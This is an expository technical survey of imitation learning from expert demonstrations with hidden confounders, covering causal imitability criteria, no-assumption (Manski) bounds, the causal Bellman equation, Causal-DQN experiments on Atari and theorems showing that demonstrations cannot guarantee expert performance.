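# Partial identification and worst-case policies for imitation from confounded demonstrations

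## Hidden confounders in expert demonstrations

Imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which an agent, the imitator, learns to act from a record of an expert acting. The record lists the situations the expert faced and the actions the expert took, such as the positions of nearby cars and the driver's acceleration, or a patient's readings and the doctor's prescription. It usually contains no reward (a score for how well things went), because nobody has specified a good one. Offline reinforcement learning also uses a fixed record, but its record includes rewards, and it looks for the way of acting that would earn the most reward.

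Imitation learning is difficult when the expert knew something that the record omits. For example, a drone filming a motorway from above does not capture the tail light that a driver sees on the car in front. If the missing variable affects both the recorded action and what follows it, it is a hidden confounder. The demonstrations are then consistent with many different environments, and collecting more of them does not show which environment is the true one. Partial identification, developed in statistics and econometrics, is a way to find what all of those environments have in common. It gives a range for a policy's performance when the exact value cannot be determined, and it lets a learner pick the policy that does best in the least favourable case. Imitation learning researchers took up the problem late. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey of the field, describes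 previous work as either ignoring confounders or relying on fully observable variables.

### Decision processes and policy value

The usual model is the Markov decision process. At each step, an agent in state s takes an action x, receives a reward y and moves to a new state s′. The transition function T(s, x, s′) gives the probability that action x in state s leads to s′, and the reward function R(s, x) gives the average immediate reward. The past affects future states and rewards only through the current state. A policy π(x | s) assigns a probability to each action in each state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 multiplies a reward that arrives k steps later by γ^k.

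The value of a policy is the expected total discounted reward if an agent actually ran it. Starting from state s, it satisfies the Bellman equation, which splits the total into the reward now and the value of wherever the agent lands next:

V(s) = Σₓ π(x | s) [ R(s, x) + γ Σₛ′ T(s, x, s′) V(s′) ]

The policy's value also equals the sum of R(s, x) π(x | s) ρ(s) over all states and actions, where the occupancy measure ρ(s) is the discounted number of times the policy visits state s. This form is useful for imitation because the reward appears in it only once. If R is the same function for the expert and the imitator, an imitator that visits each state and takes each action there as often as the expert does achieves the same value, whatever R is.

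Behaviour cloning fits the expert's action frequencies P(x | s) by supervised learning. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a reward function that explains the expert's behaviour, then chooses actions to maximise it, so it can outperform the expert. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) gives the example of a driver who, because of operating error, picks the worse of two actions one time in ten. Behaviour cloning reproduces the error and earns 90 per cent of the maximum reward, while an inverse reinforcement learner that knows only the sign of the reward picks the better action every time.

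Estimating a policy's value from data that another policy generated is off-policy evaluation. The rule that produced the data is the behaviour policy, and the probability it gives to an action is that action's propensity. The standard tool is importance weighting. For a single decision,

value of π = average over the record of Y · π(X | S) / P(X | S)

so an action that π would take twice as often as the expert did counts double. Over a sequence of decisions the ratios multiply. The formula needs every action that π might take to appear in the data, and it needs the recorded state to account for everything that the expert's choice and its consequences have in common. If the expert also responded to a hidden variable u, the true propensity is P(x | s, u). The record supplies only the nominal propensity P(x | s), which averages over u, and weighting by it leaves the bias in place.

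### Seeing an action and setting it

P(y | x) is the frequency of outcome y among cases where someone was observed taking action x. P(y | do(x)) is the frequency of y if someone imposed x on every case, regardless of what would otherwise have determined the action. An imitator learns from demonstrations that reflect P(y | x), but its outcomes once deployed depend on P(y | do(x)).

Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate the difference with a clinic whose records omit patients' age, scaled to be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Physicians give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of patients and treatment 1 to everyone else. A patient recovers under treatment 0 if their age is below 0.4, and under treatment 1 if it is below 0.4 − Δ. With Δ = 0.2, nobody recorded as receiving treatment 0 recovers, because they are all older than 0.8, while a quarter of those receiving treatment 1 do. Yet if everyone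 received the same treatment, 40 per cent would recover under treatment 0 and only 20 per cent under treatment 1. Ranking the treatments by their recorded recovery rates therefore puts them in the wrong order, and collecting more records of the same kind would not correct this.

A quantity is identified if unlimited data and the assumptions together determine it exactly, and partially identified if they only narrow it to a set of possible values. Without hidden confounding, P(y | do(x)) equals P(y | x) within each state, so recorded rewards and transitions determine the value of every policy that takes only actions found in the data. With hidden confounding, the recorded rewards and transitions generally do not determine these policy values.

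A stock-control example from the same work shows how wide the gap can be. Each day a manager sees whether the stock is full and decides whether to order. An unrecorded operating error, present nine days in ten, reverses the decision and also affects the day's profit and the next day's stock. Recorded profit averages 0.1 a day regardless of stock and order, for a discounted total of 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1 at γ = 0.9. But an automated rule of ordering exactly when the stock is full would earn 0.82 a day, for a total of 8.2. A second shop that makes a profit one day in ten, whatever anyone does, could have identical records, and there the same rule would earn a total of 1. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for any Markov decision process whose structure allows such confounding, another exists with the same recorded transitions and average rewards but different effects of actions.

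### The two-armed example

*Causal Imitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the smallest example of how a hidden confounder damages imitation. There are two actions, 0 and 1, and a hidden bit U that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The reward is 1 if the action differs from U and 0 otherwise. The expert sees U, always chooses the opposite action, and so always earns 1.

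Because U is fair, the expert plays each arm half the time. An imitator that copies those frequencies without seeing U picks an arm that differs from U half the time, so it earns 0.5 on average. Better learning would not help, because any policy that cannot see U earns 0.5 here, including "always play arm 1".

Suppose the record did include rewards. Every row would show a reward of 1. Importance weighting then computes, for any policy π,

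0.5 · 1 · π(0)/0.5 + 0.5 · 1 · π(1)/0.5 = 1

and reports that every policy is perfect. Bareinboim and colleagues carry the calculation through for inverse reinforcement learning: the method concludes that any policy whatever equals the expert, and the one it deploys earns half as much.

The estimate of 1 would be correct in an environment where both arms always pay and the expert tosses a coin to choose between them, and that environment would produce exactly the same record. In every environment consistent with the record, arm 1 pays on the half of occasions when the expert chooses it, but its payoff on the other half is unobserved. The value of always playing arm 1 therefore lies between 0.5 and 1, and further demonstrations cannot narrow this range.

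### Value, behaviour and performance

Three questions about expert demonstrations with hidden confounders can have different answers: whether a policy's value is identified, whether the expert's behaviour is identified, and whether an imitator can match the expert's performance.

A policy's value is the hardest quantity to identify. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2020), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, point out that when the reward is unrecorded and unspecified, demonstrations alone do not identify the value of policies that affect it, even without a hidden confounder. An imitator can avoid this problem by assuming that the expert performs well and trying to match that performance without learning its value.

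Whether the expert's behaviour is identified depends on what counts as behaviour. The nominal frequencies P(x | s) always are. The rule that produced them may not be: in the two-armed example, an expert who reads U and a gambler who tosses a coin leave the same column of actions. It also matters whether the expert can see the confounder. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), a thesis on learning from such data, treats a confounder visible to the expert as privileged information. The history of earlier states and actions may carry traces of it, and a policy that takes the history as input can then recover what the expert was doing. A confounder that the expert cannot see either, like the operating error in the shop, is noise that contaminates the demonstrations and creates spurious correlations, so that faithful copying reproduces the contamination.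 (With a single decision and a fresh coin, as in the two-armed example, there is no history to use.)

Zhang and colleagues call matching the expert "orthogonal" to identifying the value, and they give an example in each direction. In one, the action X affects an intermediate variable W, and W alone determines the reward Y, which nobody records. If no hidden variable links X and Y, an imitator that copies the frequencies P(x) reproduces the distribution of W and therefore of Y, so it matches the expert even though the value is still unknown.

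The next example adds a hidden fair bit U. The expert sets X equal to U, W copies X, and the reward Y is 1 when W equals U and 0 otherwise, so the expert always earns 1. If the data include Y, the front-door formula from causal inference identifies the value of every policy by combining the effect of X on W with the effect of W on Y. Every policy available to the imitator has value 0.5, so the imitator knows its exact expected reward and knows that it cannot match the expert.

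### When an imitator can match the expert

Zhang and colleagues ask when an imitator can match an expert's performance, given a causal diagram, a graph with an arrow wherever one variable directly influences another. By their standard, a single policy computed from the data must reproduce the expert's reward distribution in every environment the diagram allows. In the easy case, the imitator observes everything the expert acted on and no hidden common cause affects the action, so behaviour cloning is correct.

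For the remaining cases, they prove that the π-backdoor criterion is necessary and sufficient when there is a single decision. The criterion is met if some set Z of variables, all available to the imitator, blocks every path between the action X and the reward Y that remains after the arrows leaving X are deleted. If such a set exists, the imitator should copy P(x | z). If none exists, no policy meets the requirement.

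In the driving example, Z holds the speeds and positions of the cars, and L is the tail light that the drone misses. L affects both the driver's acceleration X and the resulting reward Y, so the path X ← L → Y stays open and the criterion fails. In a version with binary variables, the driver earns 1 and an imitator that copies P(x | z) earns 0.5. Without the arrow from L to Y, Z would suffice, even though the imitator still never sees the light. Missing one of the expert's inputs does harm only when that input is also connected to the reward by a path that the imitator's variables don't block.

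Extra inputs can also do harm. Zhang and colleagues add the braking of a car in the left lane, which depends on the tail light and the weather. The weather also affects the reward. Conditioning on the braking makes the light and the weather informative about each other, which opens a path that was closed. In their simulation, the L1 distance from the expert's reward distribution was 0.0018 for an imitator that used only the front car's speed and 0.2937 for one that also used the braking.

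Imitation may still be possible when the criterion is not met, because the criterion covers every environment the diagram permits, and the observed data may rule out those where imitation fails. Zhang and colleagues call this practical imitability. In one of their examples, the diagram alone does not guarantee that an imitator can match the expert, but the front-door formula shows that always taking action 0 succeeds with probability 0.82, the same as the expert.

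The criterion extends to sequences of decisions. Each action must either pass its own backdoor test or stop affecting the outcome once the imitator controls the later actions. Under the second condition, a well-informed late decision can make up for an early one that the imitator had to make without the relevant information.

For long tasks the exact computation becomes unwieldy. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) solve the problem on a short window of steps and slide the window along. They prove this correct if confounding reaches back only a bounded number of steps and the causal structure repeats. They then feed the permitted variables to two existing inverse-reinforcement-learning algorithms, producing Causal SQIL and Causal IQ-Learn. In their main test, a simulated four-legged robot crosses a maze in a hidden wind. The imitator cannot observe its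 own orientation and has only a compass that the wind disturbs. The causal versions ignore the compass. On the large maze, the expert succeeded 55.9 per cent of the time, Causal IQ-Learn 58.9 and Causal SQIL 45.0, while the four methods that used every available variable never succeeded. The contrast nearly disappears with a humanoid robot in a large maze, where the expert succeeded 7.0 per cent of the time, the best causal methods 8.0 and plain cloning 5.0.

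These results are stronger evidence about changing conditions than about matching an expert in a fixed environment. During training, under the same wind as in the demonstrations, the methods that kept the compass did about as well as the others and sometimes better. They failed only when the distribution of the wind changed, so testing under the original conditions would not have revealed the problem. The approach also requires a known causal diagram. Tagor and colleagues acknowledge that hiding the robot's orientation violates the full condition for imitability, so the good scores in that maze are empirical and not guaranteed by a theorem.

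This condition is easily violated. Experts often notice things that the sensors miss and that directly affect the outcome, like the tail light, and then no admissible set exists. In other applications, nobody can confirm that the diagram is correct. Ruan and colleagues prove that when hidden variables confound both rewards and transitions, demonstrations cannot guarantee expert performance. Extra information, such as an instrument (a variable that shifts the action and affects the outcome in no other way), can sometimes solve this problem. Without it, the learner has to consider every environment consistent with the recorded data, using methods from partial identification.

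## Bounds that assume nothing about the hidden confounder

*Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects* (Manski, 1990) introduced the first method of this kind, in economics. It bounds a treatment's effect using only the data and the known range of the outcome. Such no-assumption bounds hold regardless of why the expert chose its actions, how many hidden variables there are, or how strong their effects are.

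### One decision

Suppose an imitator will always take action x in state s. The recorded cases in that state fall into two groups. In one, the expert took x anyway, so imposing x changes nothing and the mean reward is the recorded mean, R̃(s, x). In the other, the expert did something else, and nobody saw what x would have led to. The true mean reward is the average of the two groups, weighted by their size:

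R(s, x) = R̃(s, x) P(x | s) + m (1 − P(x | s))

Here m is the mean reward that the second group would have received under x. Tabarrok (2008), in *Manski Bounds*, a short exposition of the method, asks what is the least that anyone can assume about such an unseen quantity. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then so does m, which gives

R̃(s, x) P(x | s) ≤ R(s, x) ≤ R̃(s, x) P(x | s) + 1 − P(x | s)

If rewards instead lie between a and b, the unseen group contributes between a(1 − P(x | s)) and b(1 − P(x | s)).

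Suppose the expert gave the action to 50 of 100 cases, and 30 of those 50 succeeded. If all 100 had received it, the same 30 would have succeeded and the same 20 would have failed, but the other 50 might all have failed or all have succeeded. The success rate if everyone got the action therefore lies between 0.30 and 0.80. The recorded rate among the treated cases, 0.60, is inside that range, but it is correct only if the untreated cases would have succeeded at the same rate.

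The width of the range, 0.50, is the share of cases that did not get the action. A different success rate among the treated cases would shift the range but not change its width. More data would locate the two ends more precisely but would not bring them closer together. The range narrows only if the expert takes the action more often. If the expert took it in 90 per cent of cases, the width would be 0.10. The bounds are sharp, because the same record would result whether all the untreated cases would have failed or all would have succeeded under the action.

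In the clinic with no record of age, physicians gave treatment 0 to a fifth of patients, and none of them recovered. The recovery rate if everyone got treatment 0 therefore lies between 0 and 0.8. Physicians gave treatment 1 to the other four fifths, and a quarter of them recovered, so the recovery rate if everyone got treatment 1 lies between 0.2 and 0.4. Each range contains the true rate, which was 0.4 for treatment 0 and 0.2 for treatment 1.

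Demonstrations usually omit rewards, in which case R̃ is missing too. Ruan and colleagues handle this by supposing that the learner has a family of candidate reward functions that includes the recorded mean reward, and they apply the bound to each candidate. (The same bounds are the raw material of their proof that demonstrations alone cannot guarantee expert performance.)

### Transitions and long-run value

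The argument carries over to the next state with no new ideas. When the expert took x, the record shows where it led, and otherwise it could have led anywhere. If T̃(s, x, s′) is the recorded frequency of landing in s′ after taking x in s, the true transition probability satisfies

T̃(s, x, s′) P(x | s) ≤ T(s, x, s′) ≤ T̃(s, x, s′) P(x | s) + 1 − P(x | s)

This bound does not require rewards. The next-state probabilities must still add up to one, so the unseen share 1 − P(x | s) can go to one state or be split among several, but it cannot raise every state's probability to its upper limit at once.

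In 2019 Zhang and Bareinboim derived bounds on the dynamics of multi-stage treatment plans in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, as part of a method for speeding up online learning. That work covered a fixed number of stages and required a model of the dynamics. Zhang and Bareinboim (2024), in *Eligibility Traces for Confounding Robust Off-Policy Evaluation*, removed both restrictions by putting the reward and transition bounds directly into the Bellman equation. Let V̲ be the lower bound on a policy's value and Q̲(s, x) the lower bound on the value of taking x once in s and following the policy afterwards. Then

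Q̲(s, x) = P(x | s) [ R̃(s, x) + γ Σₛ′ T̃(s, x, s′) V̲(s′) ] + (1 − P(x | s)) [ a + γ minₛ′ V̲(s′) ]

V̲(s) = Σₓ π(x | s) Q̲(s, x)

The first bracket is the ordinary Bellman equation, computed from recorded frequencies and weighted by how often the expert took x. The remaining weight goes to the worst case, which is the lowest possible reward, a, followed by a move to the worst state. Replacing a with b and the minimum with a maximum gives the upper bound. Zhang and Bareinboim call this the causal Bellman equation and prove that its bounds are sharp.

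The bounds' one assumption about the hidden confounder is that it is memoryless, meaning that it is drawn afresh at each step, independently of everything that came before. Its effect within a step can be arbitrarily strong. But a patient's unrecorded frailty violates the assumption because it lasts from one visit to the next.

The 60 per cent example shows how the bounds behave over time. Suppose the same decision recurs for ever in a single state, with γ = 0.9. Always taking the action is then worth between 0.30 / 0.1 = 3 and 0.80 / 0.1 = 8, so the range is still half as wide as the full scale from 0 to 10. Now add a second state, a dead end where the record shows only zero rewards and no exits. Nobody in the record ever moved from the first state to the dead end. Still, on the half of occasions when the expert did something else, the action might have led there. The lower bound for the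 first state becomes

V̲ = 0.5 (0.6 + 0.9 V̲) + 0.5 · 0, so V̲ = 0.30 / 0.55 ≈ 0.55

while the upper bound stays at 8. The mere existence of a bad state cuts the guaranteed value from 3 to about 0.55. In effect the lower bound multiplies the discount factor by P(x | s) at every step, so here future rewards shrink by a factor of 0.45 per step instead of 0.9, and anything more than a few steps ahead hardly counts. Part of this pessimism is physically absurd, since the minimum runs over all states, including ones that no action could reach in a single step. A designer who knows which moves are impossible can take the minimum over the remaining ones and get a higher floor, but that knowledge has to come from outside the record.

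Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) encounter the same problem in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, where they study how a recorded run would have gone under different actions, with no hidden confounders. They observe that bounds without further assumptions are often 0 to 1, which is useless, and that loose bounds compound over several steps. In a three-state example, adding two assumptions about the mechanism narrows two transition probabilities from anywhere between 0 and 1 to exactly 0.4 and 0.6. One of these assumptions is that observing an outcome cannot make it less likely in the counterfactual case.

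### Estimating the bounds from a record

Solving the causal Bellman equation directly requires estimates of P, R̃ and T̃ for every state and action. Zhang and Bareinboim avoid this by adapting temporal-difference learning, which adjusts a running estimate of a state's value after each recorded step. For the lower bound, their algorithm moves the estimate V(sₜ) towards

π(xₜ | sₜ) [ yₜ + γ V(sₜ₊₁) ] + (1 − π(xₜ | sₜ)) [ a + γ minₛ V(s) ]

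The estimate follows the recorded reward and next state if the policy under evaluation would certainly have taken the recorded action, and the worst case if it would certainly have taken a different one. An eligibility trace, which is a decaying record of recently visited states, also applies each correction to those states. Zhang and Bareinboim prove that the estimates converge to the bounds.

Unlike importance weighting, the new algorithm never divides by the expert's propensity, so it works even without overlap, when the policy takes an action that the expert never took. The algorithm gives such an action the widest possible range.

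Zhang and Bareinboim tested the method in a small grid where an agent walks to a goal, loses one point per step, and is pushed around by wind. In one test, the behaviour policy could sense the wind, but the recorded data omitted it. In the other, the behaviour policy always went to the centre and then down, so parts of the grid had no recorded examples of the moves under evaluation. With 50,000 samples, standard methods gave estimates far from the true value in both tests, while the new bounds contained it, as the theorems predict. Bounds that are much too wide would also contain the true value, so containing it is not enough to make them useful for choosing a policy.

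### Ranking policies with wide bounds

One objection is that ranges this wide cannot settle which policy is better. For a single decision between two actions with a success-or-failure outcome, Tabarrok shows that the range for the difference in their success probabilities always has width 1 and always includes zero. Without data, the difference could be anything from −1 to 1, so the data halve the width of the range but don't show which action is better.

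Tabarrok's example uses Manski and Nagin's records of 13,197 juvenile offenders in Utah between 1970 and 1974. Judges sent 11 per cent of them to residential treatment, and 77 per cent of that group reoffended within two years, compared with 59 per cent of the rest. In a naive comparison, residential treatment raises reoffending by 18 percentage points. The no-assumption bounds on the effect run from a reduction of 56 points to an increase of 44.

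The objection also holds for long-run values, because an environment in which actions do nothing can reproduce any record exactly, given the right distribution for the hidden variable. In each state of such an environment, the hidden variable alone determines the reward and the next state, and the expert sees this variable and picks its action to match. The second shop in the stock-control example was of this type. Every policy, including the expert's, has the same value in such an environment. So when everything the learner knows comes from the same confounded record, no-assumption bounds can never prove that one policy is strictly better than another, or strictly better than the expert's. At best they can show that one action is no worse than another. With two actions and a success-or-failure outcome, this happens only if every recorded use of the first succeeded and every recorded use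 of the second failed.

Bounds can rank two actions when the success rate of one is known from another source. Suppose a trial has shown that a standard treatment succeeds 25 per cent of the time. The action in the 60 per cent example succeeds at least 30 per cent of the time, so it is better, whatever the hidden confounder is. It is worse than a treatment that succeeds 85 per cent of the time, but the bounds can't settle how it compares with one that succeeds 50 per cent of the time. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, calls this use of bounds conservative deployment, where a system acts only if the lower bound clears a threshold. A hospital that needs a treatment to beat a known minimum can use even a wide range, provided the minimum is below the lower bound.

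The other way to get a ranking is to assume more, but the Utah data show that the ranking can then depend on the assumption chosen. One assumption is that judges choose whichever option they expect to reduce reoffending, much like the assumption in imitation learning that the expert is competent. Another is that judges send the worst offenders to residential treatment whether or not they expect it to reduce reoffending. Tabarrok reports results that combine each assumption with an instrument, the judicial district, which is assumed to affect sentencing but not how well treatment works. For offenders with one prior referral, the same data imply that residential treatment raises reoffending by 7 to 19 points under the first assumption and lowers it by 8 to 59 points under the second.

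A learner that has to act anyway can choose the policy with the highest floor. For a single decision with rewards between 0 and 1, the floor of an action is R̃(s, x) P(x | s), so this rule favours actions that the expert took often and with good results. The rule can pick the wrong action. In the clinic, the floors are 0 for treatment 0 and 0.2 for treatment 1, so it picks treatment 1, which actually cures half as many people. Treatment 1 does meet the guarantee of 0.2, but the rule passes over the better treatment because the physicians rarely tried it.

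### Playing for the worst environment

It takes experiments to find out whether choosing by the floor works in large problems. In *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) built the causal Bellman equation into the Deep Q-Network (DQN) and called the result Causal-DQN. DQN is a standard algorithm that trains a neural network to estimate Q(s, x), the total reward from taking action x in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards.

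After a recorded step from s to s′ with reward y, ordinary DQN moves its estimate for the recorded action towards y + γ maxₓ′ Q(s′, x′) and leaves the other estimates unchanged. Causal-DQN updates the recorded action's estimate in the same way, but also moves the estimate for every other action towards a + γ minₛ′ maxₓ′ Q(s′, x′), where a is the lowest reward and the second term is the discounted value of the best play from the worst state. It approximates the worst state by sampling states at random and keeping the one with the lowest estimate. Over many visits to s, action x gets the ordinary target a fraction P(x | s) of the time and the pessimistic target otherwise, so its estimate settles at the lower bound. In the one-step 60 per cent example, half the targets average 0.6 and half are 0, which gives 0.30.

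Li and colleagues tested it on twelve Atari games, masking part of the screen from the learner but not from the trained demonstrator. In Pong, the mask hides the opponent. The demonstrator tends to hit the ball towards the centre only when the opponent is stuck in a corner, so centre shots look better than they are to a learner that cannot see the opponent.

The table gives average scores for six of the twelve games. One ordinary DQN learned by playing the masked game, and another learned from the demonstrator's play, as Causal-DQN did. The last row covers all twelve games, on a scale where random play scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 1.

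| Game | Demonstrator | DQN, own play | DQN, demonstrations | Causal-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.8 | −20.8 | −20.8 | 21.0 |
| Boxing | 89.0 | −0.6 | −9.8 | 71.5 |
| Breakout | 219.2 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 131.2 |
| Gopher | 5,480.6 | 288.8 | 752.0 | 7,327.2 |
| Ms Pac-Man | 2,316.8 | 1,191.6 | 881.8 | 1,747.6 |
| Seaquest | 1,412.4 | 237.2 | 281.6 | 980.0 |
| Mean, all twelve (scaled) | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 1.04 |

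Causal-DQN beat the demonstrator in seven of the twelve games. A third baseline, with a memory of earlier frames, averaged 0.09. In Gopher, where the player guards carrots from a burrowing animal, the demonstrator tracked the animal as it moved underground. The learner could not see the tunnel, so it waited near the centre and moved when the animal surfaced, which worked better.

It is hard to say how much of these large gaps comes from handling confounding. Li and colleagues chose masks that hide things a good player can do without, such as the score or the remaining lives, so a strong policy was always available to a learner with the restricted view. Training lasted one million steps, and they note that the DQN learning from its own play usually starts to improve only after about three million. All three baselines were also plain DQN variants, and plain DQN is known to do badly on another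 agent's data even without confounding, because it overrates actions that the data rarely contain. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* treats this problem separately from confounding, with conservative objectives for gaps in the data and causal adjustment for hidden variables. Causal-DQN's pessimistic target addresses both problems, so a comparison with behaviour cloning, or with a conservative method that ignores confounding, would help to separate the two effects.

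The theorem does not quite cover these games either. It requires a memoryless confounder, but an opponent's position or a score carries over from one frame to the next. The learner also trained on live play by the demonstrator rather than on a fixed record, with occasional random actions mixed in that served as small unconfounded experiments.

Causal-DQN's scaled average was 0.55 against a second and mostly stronger demonstrator. Its raw scores rose in most games (in Breakout, from 131 to 408), but in Boxing its score fell to −16.9 while the demonstrator scored 100, the maximum. The mask covered the right half of the ring, where this demonstrator tended to fight, so the visible half contained almost nothing to learn from. When Li and colleagues masked the left half instead, Causal-DQN also scored 100.

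## Proofs that demonstrations alone cannot guarantee expert performance

The policy with the best worst-case return often guarantees much less than the expert earned. Imitation learning aims for a policy that does at least as well as the expert, whichever of the compatible environments is the true one. Ruan and colleagues prove that confounded demonstrations cannot in general provide such a policy. Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues (2021), in *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, reach a similar conclusion under different assumptions. Ruan and colleagues study an imitator that never sees what the expert saw, whereas Tennenholtz and colleagues study one that sees all of it once deployed but has no reward from which to learn how to use it.

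### An environment that defeats every imitator

Ruan and colleagues start from four premises:

1. At every step a fresh hidden variable u may affect the expert's action, the reward and the next state, all at once and with any strength.
2. The expert sees the state s and the hidden variable u, while the imitator sees only s.
3. Rewards lie between 0 and 1.
4. Every combination of states, actions and rewards has a positive probability in the record. This premise is called positivity.

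Their Theorem 1 states that for any such record, some environment reproduces the record exactly, and in that environment every policy π(x | s) has a lower value than the expert from every state.

One way to build this environment is to draw a new hidden variable at every step. In state s, the variable specifies an action, a reward and a next state, drawn jointly with the frequencies in the record for s. The expert sees the variable and plays the specified action. Anyone who plays that action receives the specified reward and moves to the specified next state, while anyone who plays a different action receives nothing. Since the expert always plays the specified action, its behavior reproduces the recorded frequencies exactly.

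For a single decision the proof takes five lines.

1. An imitator that plays x succeeds in matching the hidden choice with probability P(x | s), and then earns R̃(s, x) on average. The true mean reward is therefore R(s, x) = R̃(s, x) P(x | s), which is the lower no-assumption bound.
2. An imitator with policy π earns Σₓ π(x | s) R̃(s, x) P(x | s).
3. The expert earns Σₓ R̃(s, x) P(x | s).
4. The expert's advantage is the difference, Σₓ (1 − π(x | s)) R̃(s, x) P(x | s).
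5. No term in this sum is negative. The probabilities π(x | s) add up to one, so with two or more actions at least one of them has π(x | s) < 1. By positivity, R̃(s, x) P(x | s) is above zero for that action, so the advantage is strictly positive.

In this construction, the expert earns the sum of several positive numbers, while an imitator earns a weighted average of them. If the expert takes action A half the time and succeeds in 60 per cent of those cases, and takes B the other half and succeeds in 40 per cent, the numbers are 0.30 and 0.20. The expert then earns 0.50, an imitator that always plays A earns 0.30, and one that copies the expert's frequencies earns 0.25. The earlier two-armed example uses the same construction, with each arm contributing 0.5.

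Every imitator policy falls short of the expert in the same constructed environment. This result is stronger than necessary, since ruling out a guarantee only requires finding, for each policy, some environment where that policy falls short. Even an imitator with a complete description of the environment would fail, because it could not see u. Recorded rewards would not help, because the constructed environment reproduces them along with the states and actions. The history of earlier steps would not help either, because u is drawn afresh at each step.

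*RAIL* (2026), which presents a method for training a "teacher" policy that a less well-informed "student" can copy, describes a related limit called an irreducible imitation gap. If the teacher acts differently in two situations that look the same to the student, no amount of training brings the student's copying error to zero. The gap disappears if, given what the student sees, the teacher's action is independent of the rest of what the teacher sees. But a copying error reduces reward only if the hidden information also affects the outcome, as the tail light does. In Ruan and colleagues' construction, the hidden information affects the outcome as strongly as possible.

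### From one step to many

In a sequence of decisions, a wrong action in the constructed environment also sends the imitator to the worst state, the one from which the expert's future value is lowest. Ruan and colleagues prove the result by working backwards from the last step, where only the immediate reward matters and so the one-step proof applies. Suppose the imitator's value is lower than the expert's in every state at step t + 1. Then it is also lower at step t, for three reasons. The imitator earns less immediately, by the one-step proof. It reaches each of the better states no more often than the expert does, because it gets there only when its action matches the hidden choice. And from whichever state it reaches, its future value is lower than the expert's would be.

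For example, suppose there are two possible next states, worth 0.8 and 0.2 to the expert. The expert reaches the better state by taking A on 40 per cent of all occasions and by taking B on another 30 per cent, so its next state is worth 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62 on average. An imitator that always takes A reaches the better state only 40 per cent of the time, so its next state is worth less than 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44 on average.

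The same reasoning applies to tasks that never end. If the imitator's immediate reward is at least δ lower than the expert's in every state, its total discounted reward is at least δ / (1 − γ) lower, where γ is the discount factor. In the example with actions A and B, repeated forever with γ = 0.9, the expert's total discounted reward is 5 and the best imitator's is 3.

### The test on 1,000 decision processes

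Ruan and colleagues sampled 1,000 decision processes with two states, two actions and a reward of 0 or 1. The expert saw the state and a hidden variable, while the imitators saw only the state. The imitators performed worse than the expert every time, and the gap was rarely as small as 0.5.

The published details of one of the 1,000 suggest that this result does not show that imitation nearly always fails under confounding. Ruan and colleagues list the frequency of each action, reward and next state in each state, which is enough to calculate the expert's value and the worst case for an imitator. With γ = 0.9, the expert's value is 4.06. In the worst-case environment, the best policy always plays action 0 and is worth 2.16, so the gap is 1.90. They report a gap of 1.9019 for their algorithm, which did better than behaviour cloning and generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a standard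 method that trains the imitator until a classifier cannot distinguish its behaviour from the expert's.

The close agreement suggests that the records were random but the environments behind them were the worst possible. If so, the experiment is a good check of the theorem's construction but doesn't estimate how often imitators fail. Very different environments fit the same frequencies. In one where actions have no effect, every policy is worth 4.06, the same as the expert's. In the most favourable one, always playing action 1 is worth about 8.1, twice as much as the expert's policy.

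### Policies that leave the same record

Tennenholtz and colleagues consider a hidden variable, which they call the context, that stays fixed for a whole episode. When a care robot dresses a patient, for example, the context could be the patient's impairment. The context may affect rewards, transitions or both. The expert saw it and acted optimally, but the demonstrations omit it.

Their imitator has advantages over the one in Ruan and colleagues' theorem. It can act in the real environment, where it sees the context, so it can learn how actions change the state and how common each context is. It can also run any policy π(x | s, c) that the expert could have run, where c is the context. It can observe everything there except the reward. It can therefore run an optimal policy, and the question is whether it can identify one from the demonstrations.

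Tennenholtz and colleagues define a set of policies called the ambiguity set. Let d(s, x) be the discounted share of time that a policy spends in state s taking action x, averaged over contexts. The ambiguity set contains every deterministic policy whose d(s, x) in the real environment would match that of the expert's data for every state and action.

If each context is as common in the data as in the real environment, the demonstrations cannot rule out any member of the set (Theorem 1 of Tennenholtz and colleagues). The proof takes an arbitrary member π₀ and defines a reward that is 1 when the action is the one π₀ would take in that state and context, and 0 otherwise. Under this reward, π₀ is optimal and the real expert is not. An expert that followed π₀ would also have produced the same frequencies. Assuming that the expert acted optimally does not help, because each member of the set is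 optimal for some reward.

A policy can match how often the expert visits each state and still get the lowest possible reward. In the smallest example, an agent starts in state A and moves to B or C, and two contexts are equally likely. In one context B gives a reward of 1 and C gives 0, and in the other the rewards are reversed. The expert always goes to the rewarded state, so it visits B half the time and C half the time. A policy that always goes to the unrewarded state also visits each half the time, but its reward is always 0.

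The ambiguity set is sometimes larger than it needs to be, because membership depends only on action frequencies at each step, not on which actions occur together in an episode. Suppose every episode passes through two states in turn, whatever the agent does, and two contexts are again equally likely. The expert plays 0 in both states in one context and 1 in both states in the other. Four deterministic policies produce each action half the time in each state, so all four are in the set. But the expert's action sequence is always 0, 0 or 1, 1, while two of the four policies would produce 0, 1 and 1, 0. Comparing whole episodes rules out those two, but not the policy that does the opposite of the expert in each context, so the worst mistake remains possible.

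### What averaging over the set guarantees

If the imitator cannot identify the right member of the set, it can choose one at random at the start of each episode and follow it to the end. Tennenholtz and colleagues show that the value of doing so is the plain average of the members' values. If a share α of the set is optimal, with value V*, and the worst member has value V_min, then

value of random choice ≥ α V* + (1 − α) V_min

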